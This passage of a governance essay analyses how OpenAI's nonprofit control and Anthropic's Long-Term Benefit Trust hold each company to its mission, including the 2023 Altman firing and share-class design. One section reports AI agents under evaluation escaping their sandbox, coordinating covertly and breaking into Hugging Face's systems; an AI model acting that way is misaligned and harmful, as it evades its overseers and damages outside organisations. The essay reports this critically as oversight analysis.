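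Changing the mission can also require the consent of someone outside the company. Danish foundations need their regulator's approval to adopt a new purpose. American courts can revise a charitable purpose that has become illegal or impracticable. Officials have motives of their own, as the Hershey case showed, so it helps if they must give public reasons for their decisions and someone can appeal them.

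Anthropic's trust has a different design. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. The arrangement is therefore easier to correct while it is new than later, when the technology is more powerful. Fried thinks the mechanism will keep the trustees reasonable, and in Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026) he predicts that they will give way if investors strongly dislike their plans.

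That would reassure an investor more than a member of the public. Fried and Reiter accept that the mechanism also makes trustees less able to pursue the mission and more likely to do too little. Shareholders are well placed to stop trustees who are wasting the company's money. But they also lose the most when trustees rightly insist on something expensive, so the override weakens the trust when it matters most.

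It would be safer to have a neutral party decide what a company's purpose means, as Ben & Jerry's briefly did. Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal had chosen to receive the first settlement payment, and in March 2024 an arbitrator decided that the rejection was reasonable. The next year's choice of groups still led to a lawsuit. No court ruled on the larger question of whether the boycott was part of the company's mission, because the directors and Unilever settled the first case.

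## Has nonprofit control held OpenAI to its mission?

OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, a power Ben & Jerry's independent directors lacked when they had to protect their company's mission. The board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back in the job within five days.

OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015 and nearly adopted a fourth. A nonprofit has been at the top of all three, but it has had less power in each new one.

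### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity and expected donations to pay for its research. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company explains that donors were never going to cover the cost of the computing power it needed. GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

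In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Its promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it follows from this. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Staying there is expensive. In both 2019 and 2025, OpenAI justified a new structure by arguing that companies with no charitable mission would otherwise overtake it.

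In 2019 the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft had no vote on the board, although according to The Decoder it invested more than $13 billion from 2019 on and reportedly claimed about 49 percent of the profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also excluded AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

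OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the profit cap and the Charter's promise as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap would give OpenAI less reason to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit. That is sensible, but a cap of 100 times the investment affects only very large returns, and an investor who has so far made three times their money wants the next product launched as much as any other shareholder does.

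### The board fires Sam Altman

In early November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three, who owned no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research center at Georgetown University. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could overrule it.

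On Friday, November 17, the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They said they remained committed to the mission but did not accuse Altman of acting against it. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours.

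The board discussed a return with Altman over the weekend, then hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company instead. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned and the company reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the removal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

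Microsoft had no say in the board's decision, but it could make that decision ruinous for OpenAI by offering to hire its staff. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. Without that offer, the threat by nine tenths of the company to resign would have been much less credible.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

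The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board that month.

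Toner gave a different account in an interview that May. She said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she was right, the dismissal did concern the mission, because directors can't hold a company to a safety mission if they don't know how it handles safety.

### Whose values prevailed?

On Peter French's theory, a corporation acts when its members follow its procedures and carry out its policies. By that standard, the dismissal was OpenAI's own act, and so was the reinstatement, since the old directors agreed to it and approved their successors. But the theory doesn't explain why OpenAI reversed the decision within a week. Pettit's warning that a group agent works only while its members cooperate is more helpful, because the directors needed the staff to carry out whatever they decided.

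Ludwig's reductionism fits the events better. On his account, a vote counts as a decision only because enough people accept the rules that give the voters their role. By Monday evening most of the company had stopped accepting those rules, so the board's vote was little more than an expression of its members' individual preferences.

On Gilbert's theory, employees who had jointly committed to pursuing whatever priorities the board properly set owed the board their cooperation, even if they disliked the result. The employees could reply that the board had broken the commitment first. They complained in their letter that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors had a point, because the Charter allows other people to fulfill OpenAI's mission, which means OpenAI doesn't have to exist for that to happen. But many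 employees seem to have understood the mission as something they would accomplish themselves, at OpenAI, under Altman.

Hess would look for the company's commitments in what its members reliably did. By 2023 they were building products and raising money under Altman, and on her theory, the board's decision might count as an outside belief that the company rejected. Bratman would put the directors in the kernel of people who shared a policy of obeying the board for the mission's sake. Many of the staff would belong to the penumbra and follow that policy only until it threatened their jobs.

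The employees also had money at stake. Many had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits and labor leaders told California's attorney general that the employees had backed Altman for the money. OpenAI answered that there was "zero support" for this claim and pointed to the years that Altman and Brockman had given to the mission. Employees could have signed the letter because they believed in Altman or because they wanted to sell their shares, and many presumably had both reasons.

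In November 2023, the board's legal power to fire the chief executive was not enough to make its decision last. If WilmerHale was right, nobody was choosing between profit and safety, so the episode was not simply a case of profit winning. A future board that wanted to remove the chief executive over a dangerous model would have to expect a similar letter from staff, and would need to give them a better explanation than this board did.

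### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed removing the nonprofit from the business almost entirely. A public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares and that its recent funding was conditional on a change of structure.

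The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters and assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI's nonprofit means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, questioned the company for months.

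On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said its board had decided this after serious deliberation and consultation with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Delaware's version is easier to believe because the board had announced the opposite plan five months earlier, investors' money depended on a new structure, and the main new pressure came from officials who could sue OpenAI.

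The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the new structure with the previous one. The coalition had campaigned against the December plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
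| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing, beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Who the directors are, and safety and security decisions |
| What is its financial share? | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | OpenAI didn't say | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety |
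| Does the promise to assist a rival apply? | Yes, under the Charter | OpenAI didn't say | OpenAI must publish the Charter, but the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation |

### What the attorneys general required

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and lets it remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26 percent for the Foundation, roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees, former employees and other investors. If each share carries one vote, investors with those stakes would need Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.

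Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is far stronger than a PBC's usual balancing duty. OpenAI's May 2025 letter to California described only the balancing duty, with no exception for safety, so the exception probably came from the attorneys general.

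The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model. It can do either even when the model is within the limits set by OpenAI's safety framework. The committee's chair can't sit on the PBC's board but may attend all of that board's meetings. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

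The memorandum also gives someone outside OpenAI a say over these terms, which Anthropic's pause pledge never did. Neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. But several of the Foundation's rights last only while it holds its special shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares. The Foundation must notify the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, which gives officials time to sue but not a veto.

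The Foundation's wealth also gives it a stake in OpenAI's growth. Its warrant entitles it to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the people who decide whether to hold back a model toward releasing it quickly. Taylor presents the same connection as an advantage, since the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. Both effects grow with the share price.

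### How the conditions have worked

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each condition that September. It judged that OpenAI was meeting most of them, though it presumed compliance where public information was lacking. It called three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent.

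The best evidence that the safety committee matters is the testimony of its chair, Kolter. He said in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This could mean that the company's leaders respect the committee even when they would rather not wait, or that the committee asked only for delays they didn't much mind. Without knowing which models it held back, for how long and why, outsiders can't tell whether it constrained anyone.

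The committee's largest known test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. It didn't realize its models were behind the break-in until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

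The mission-only rule should have applied to several of these decisions, such as whether to resume testing after the crash. But the rule binds directors, and no public evidence shows that any director heard about the problem in time. Employees made the decisions under deadlines, and the monitoring software wasn't running on those evaluations. Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that the company puts safety first in practice. That is fair, although carelessness would produce the same events as greed. Anthropic and Meta have also had models break into other organizations' systems during testing.

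OpenAI responded by slowing its training, promising new safeguards and assigning the safety committee to oversee its investigation. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, as the model neared the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk, and in September it shelved the release of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly in alignment tests. These steps were expensive, but they followed an incident that had embarrassed the company worldwide, so its leaders would have had good reason to take some of them even without a mission.

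The committee also seems to have little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation didn't have a chief executive either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The attorneys general had arranged for the nonprofit to be able to overrule the company on safety, but that would be difficult if the nonprofit relied on the company to tell it what was safe.

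### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and the business moving together. That is a reasonable concern, as the conflict between Ben & Jerry's mission board and the company's owner shows. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the PBC's directors, and seven of the eight people who held that power would have been using it on themselves or their fellow PBC directors.

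The memorandum required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not also on the PBC's board. OpenAI had planned to move an existing director off the PBC's board, but instead it added a new Foundation director, Paul Christiano, in September 2026, some weeks before the deadline. In July it had also appointed two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also serve on the PBC's board, up from seven.

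Christiano's appointment matters more than his single vote suggests. He is a leading AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, and he joined the safety committee as well as the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. Since he said this on his first day, he is unlikely to approve a release just to be agreeable. But the full board can outvote him, and nine of its other members also answer to the company's shareholders on everything except safety.

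Critics also doubt that the other directors are as independent as OpenAI says. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the company a year after the agreement, lists business ties that came out in court. They include a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs one of OpenAI's business partners, and Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties may be within the rules, because the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

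### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and by then owned xAI, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for abandoning the charitable mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion. The jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late.

OpenAI won because of a time limit on claims, so the jury never had to decide whether it had kept to its mission. This lawsuit won't answer that question unless a higher court revives the case. A time limit makes sense for a broken contract, where both sides usually know the date of the breach. It works less well for a mission, because a company can abandon one through a series of changes that each look defensible. A donor who sues after the first change has a weak case, but by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late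 to sue.

The trial still gave outsiders information that OpenAI had not published on its own. Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation, and some of the details about directors' investments all come from sworn testimony.

### What was saved and what was rewritten

People who think outside enforcers saved OpenAI's mission can point to its change of plan. In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders announced that they wanted to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. They had commercial reasons to do so, but ten months later the company restructured with the nonprofit still in control. This is the closest a value has come to constraining OpenAI.

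Charity law constrained OpenAI because its founders chose to form a charity in 2015, which gave public officials a say that no later board could vote away. Elster thought that a society adopting a constitution has no outside party to hold it to its commitments, as Ulysses' crew did by keeping him tied to the mast. Public officials played that role for OpenAI, and in 2025 they refused to release it completely from its commitments.

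OpenAI did loosen several of the constraints on it. The profit caps are gone, so the nonprofit has lost its claim to the largest profits that AGI might produce. The nonprofit no longer governs AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI. The mission used to take priority over profit in everything OpenAI did, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. For example, the directors may consider only the mission when deciding whether to release a model that can write computer viruses, but they can probably also weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to lobby against a law that would require tests for such models. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security decision, so it's unclear exactly which decisions qualify.

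None of these changes altered the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The attorneys general required the PBC's mission to be identical to the nonprofit's, and it is. But OpenAI had specified who should receive the profits and who should decide what happens to AGI in its investment terms and licensing agreements rather than in its mission, so it could change both without changing the mission.

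Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its tax filings, but this probably matters less. The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution", so a court would have at least that wording to rely on.

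The promise to assist a rival is still on OpenAI's website, in the Charter that Jennings and Bonta made OpenAI publish as the principles it will follow. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the publication requirement one of the key concessions they won. But the promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly, and Altman left it out of his 2026 principles. He wrote there only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. A company could do that without giving up its own attempt to build AGI. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it still stands by the promise and how it would carry it out.

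The Foundation has much more wealth to use for philanthropy than the old nonprofit did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that it held that much at the end of 2025 and awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The small grant total is weak evidence about its philanthropy, because the Foundation started the year with only about $14 million on hand and has since announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. If benefiting humanity mainly means paying for medical research and protection against AI's dangers, the recapitalization may have helped the mission more than anything else has. But the founders in 2015 had a more specific aim, that whoever built AGI should not be working for investors.

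OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation must consent if the sale would weaken its special shares. The safety committee's powers rest partly on a contract that the public hasn't seen. New investors may well ask for changes to both the special shares and the contract. Nine of the eleven people who would decide for the Foundation will also be directors of the company selling the shares.

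## How far can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission?

Anthropic gave the job of guarding its mission to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main power is to choose company directors. The trustees have no seats on the company's board and no financial stake in its success. By contrast, nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls.

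### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect any directors until 2023, so the company used the time to look for weaknesses and redesign it. Anthropic reasoned that the general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over how it treats them, and that AI might do the public great harm or good before laws addressed it. Public benefit status lets directors consider those effects, but they still answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore made the trust a shareholder with no financial interest in the company.

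That shareholder is the trust, which holds a special class of stock, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trust's purpose matches Anthropic's own, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. The trustees have to make sure the company balances its mission and the people it affects with its shareholders' financial interests. They aren't told to put safety above everything else, and a trustee who ignored the shareholders completely would also be failing at the job.

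The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a yearlong search, and the trustees elect their own successors. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive but don't have to follow their advice. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, present this as a balance between independence and a close working relationship. Because the terms are short, the trustees regularly reconsider one another. They can also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit.

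The lawyers' case for the trust rests on the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together. If that is right, the trustees will rarely have to choose between the two, and investors lose little by accepting the trust. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to hold up the design as an example for others.

Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the first five, has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees in October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The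 fifth seat was empty.

None of the four trustees has Christiano's background in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That may suit a group whose main task is to judge people, but it is a handicap when the trustees have to decide whether a test report that looks reassuring really is, because they will need to rely on someone else's expertise, quite possibly the company's.

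### A majority that lasted about a month

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. A comment on the 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a faster timetable, under which the trust would choose two of the five directors that July and three by November.

The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and so held four of what were by then seven board seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees still hadn't replaced him on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and under the company's certificate of incorporation the chief executive could break a tie.

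So for more than four months, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but hadn't done so. The trustees could fill the seat themselves by then, so the founders weren't blocking them. The trustees may have had a good reason to wait, such as the coming changes to the board. But the delay matters to anyone counting on the trust in an emergency, because appointing a majority is its most important power.

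### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganized its shares for the public offering in November 2026. Its new structure separates owning the company from controlling it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1 percent on general shareholder matters | No |
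| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly 10 percent of the company, as implied by the 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent, that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings. The single Class F share lets them do that and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes. They may also keep some of the votes on the shares they give away. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

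Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four founders are enough to decide how the Class F share is voted, since they need only a majority. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A serious quarrel among the founders would therefore give the public the deciding say until the founders settled it.

Anthropic justifies this by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have kept the company focused on its mission for longer than most founders do. But a share that protects the founders from investors does so whatever they decide, even if they change their minds about the mission.

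### Seven seats on the board

The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the trust's appointees were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Other shareholders elect three more directors. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of those votes, so a majority of the founders can choose all three. Before the offering, these seats belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

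The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie between the other six. But the Associated Press reports that nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust chooses most of its board, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

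The trust had a stronger position in early October, when it elected four directors outright. It now elects three and needs the committee's consent for the fourth. The prospectus cover says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. That qualifier matters because the exception concerns the seat that makes the majority.

Employees may decide who fills the seventh board seat. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give employees shares that would serve as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz reads the final filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The two accounts are consistent if employees vote when the trustees and the nominating committee can't agree on the seventh director, though the prospectus's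 cover mentions only "certain limited matters".

If it works that way, the employees are a check on both sides. They know more about the company's models than the trustees do, and many presumably joined because of its mission. They also depend on the founders for their jobs and own stock that could lose value in a long delay.

### A release the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The founders think the safeguards are adequate and want to release it in three weeks, before a rival releases something similar. The trustees want to wait six months.

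The trustees have to find out about a problem before they can act on it. The company must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch may not require notice. The trustees can ask for the test results, but they must first know there is something to ask about, and three weeks is a short time to get an answer and understand it.

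The trustees can also try to persuade the board and the company's leaders, since advising them is part of the job. The founders might well listen to a former Fed chair who told them they were making a terrible mistake. The trust has more direct power in one case, because the Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too. But the board only has to consult the trustees before amending that policy.

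If persuasion fails, the trustees can't order the company to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They have to work through the directors they chose, who have a legal duty to balance the mission with shareholders' interests. Those directors might read the same test results and agree with the founders.

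The directors might not get a vote either. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If executives can release a model on their own authority, directors who object have to call a meeting and pass a motion to stop them.

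Suppose they do, and all three of the trust's directors vote for the motion. The other three directors vote against it, and the seventh seat is empty. The motion fails because it is one vote short of a majority, and if the chief executive still has the power to break ties, he will use it in favor of the release. The launch goes ahead without anyone overruling the trustees.

The trustees can replace any of their own three directors. That helps if one of them voted with the founders, but it can't give the trustees a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made this point to the Associated Press, saying that trustees who disagree with the directors have to go through the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees also have to find replacements. They have three weeks to do so here, and the last vacancy was still unfilled after more than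 four months.

That leaves the seventh seat. The trustees nominate someone who would vote to delay, but the founders control the nominating committee and want the release, so the committee refuses its consent. If the question then goes to the employees, they have to choose between the people who run the company and trustees most of them have probably never met. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in 2023 and overwhelmingly backed their chief executive. Anthropic's might not, especially if the company's safety researchers sided with the trustees. But the model could be on the market before anyone had organized the vote.

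Suppose the trustees win anyway. Four directors can then stop the release and even dismiss Dario Amodei. The founders can't use their Class F share to remove the directors that the trust elects, but they could still threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. Business partners without votes have some influence too. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a long delay might cost Anthropic some of that money as well as sales.

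The trustees' best chance is to have a seventh director who already takes their concerns seriously before a dispute starts. The founders are much more likely to consent to such a person when no particular launch depends on the appointment, so if the trustees leave the seat empty until they need the vote, it will probably be too late to fill it.

The result is very different if investors are the ones demanding the release. If the founders and trustees both want to wait, the public shareholders can't elect a single director as long as most of the founders stick together, even if every one of those shareholders objects. The arrangement gives Anthropic strong protection from public shareholders but much weaker protection from its own founders. It helps leaders who hold the value to act on it, but constrains them only when the seventh director or the employees will side with the trustees.

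### Who can change the trust

The 2024 post about the trust argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could act against their wishes. The complaint was reasonable because Anthropic had disclosed that there was a way to bypass the trustees, but not the details of how it worked.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders can make one without the trustees. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of directors. The trustees probably agreed to the new rules for the seventh seat, because otherwise the shareholders would have had to impose them by supermajority. The trustees may have thought this a reasonable concession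 to protect the company from public investors, but it is still an early sign of how hard they are prepared to bargain.

The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required a supermajority and the trust's own consent. The provision that lets shareholders override the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public then. Neither was a separate voting agreement, which could in principle limit whom the trustees appoint. loops thought Anthropic might publish both agreements with its offering. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the prospectus, by Rijo's count, and they may include the agreements.

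The threshold for acting without the trustees is reportedly 85 percent. That figure needs some caution because Anthropic's announcement and the lawyers' account refer only to supermajorities that grow over time, and the prospectus's cover describes the trust's powers without giving a number.

Which votes count toward the threshold matters a great deal. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent and the founders' share counts as it does on general matters. The founders start with 50.1 percent and need another 34.9, which is about 70 percent of all the Class A votes. That would be hard to get, but investors angry about a long delay might well supply it. Investors could never reach 85 percent without the founders, because they have at most 49.9 percent. If the founders' share doesn't count, the founders lose this head start and their veto over public shareholders, though their Class A shares still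 help.

On the first reading, the offering has largely resolved the 2024 worry about investors, because Amazon and Google can't use their Class N shares to vote the trust away. The new worry is that the founders, whom the trustees would be trying to stop, are now the people best placed to assemble a supermajority.

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure is among the most interesting governance experiments he has seen, but that choosing five people for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. If the trust agreement were public, outsiders could at least see what the trustees have the power to do, though relying on their character would still be a gamble.

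### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, the share keeps its full 50.1 percent. Two of the founders are brother and sister, and if only three founders were left, two of them could control the share.

After it disappears, Class A shareholders will choose the three directors the founders used to choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so investors would need more than one election to replace every director they disliked. The trust keeps its Class T share, which has no expiration date.

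Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic until then and the trust will run it afterward. That seems right as a description of the board. Once the founders no longer control the nominating committee, the trustees should find it easier to fill the seventh seat with someone they want, and no single bloc of shareholders will have a guaranteed majority against them.

The trust is therefore better suited to preserving a value after the founders leave than to holding the founders to it. This is the most valuable part of the design for someone worried about who will run the company in fifteen years. Most founders with special voting shares leave behind nobody whose job is to uphold the purpose of those votes.

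However, the trustees will also lose a protection when the founders' share is gone, because ordinary investors will then cast all the general votes and could reach the supermajority needed to change the trust without other votes. A high threshold would make that difficult in a company with many small shareholders who never vote. It would be easier if a few large funds owned most of the stock and the trustees had just cost them a great deal of money.

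By then the trustees will also be people whom nobody at Anthropic today has met. Four of the first five left within about three years. Trustees choose their successors, so a slight preference for agreeable colleagues could change the trust considerably over fifteen years without anyone breaking a rule.

Anthropic has planned for someone not bound by its mission acquiring the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is useful but probably no stronger than the balancing duty of any other public benefit corporation.

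### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees have chosen directors, two of whom, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But there is no publicly confirmed case of trustees stopping or delaying a release, or making the company reverse a decision.

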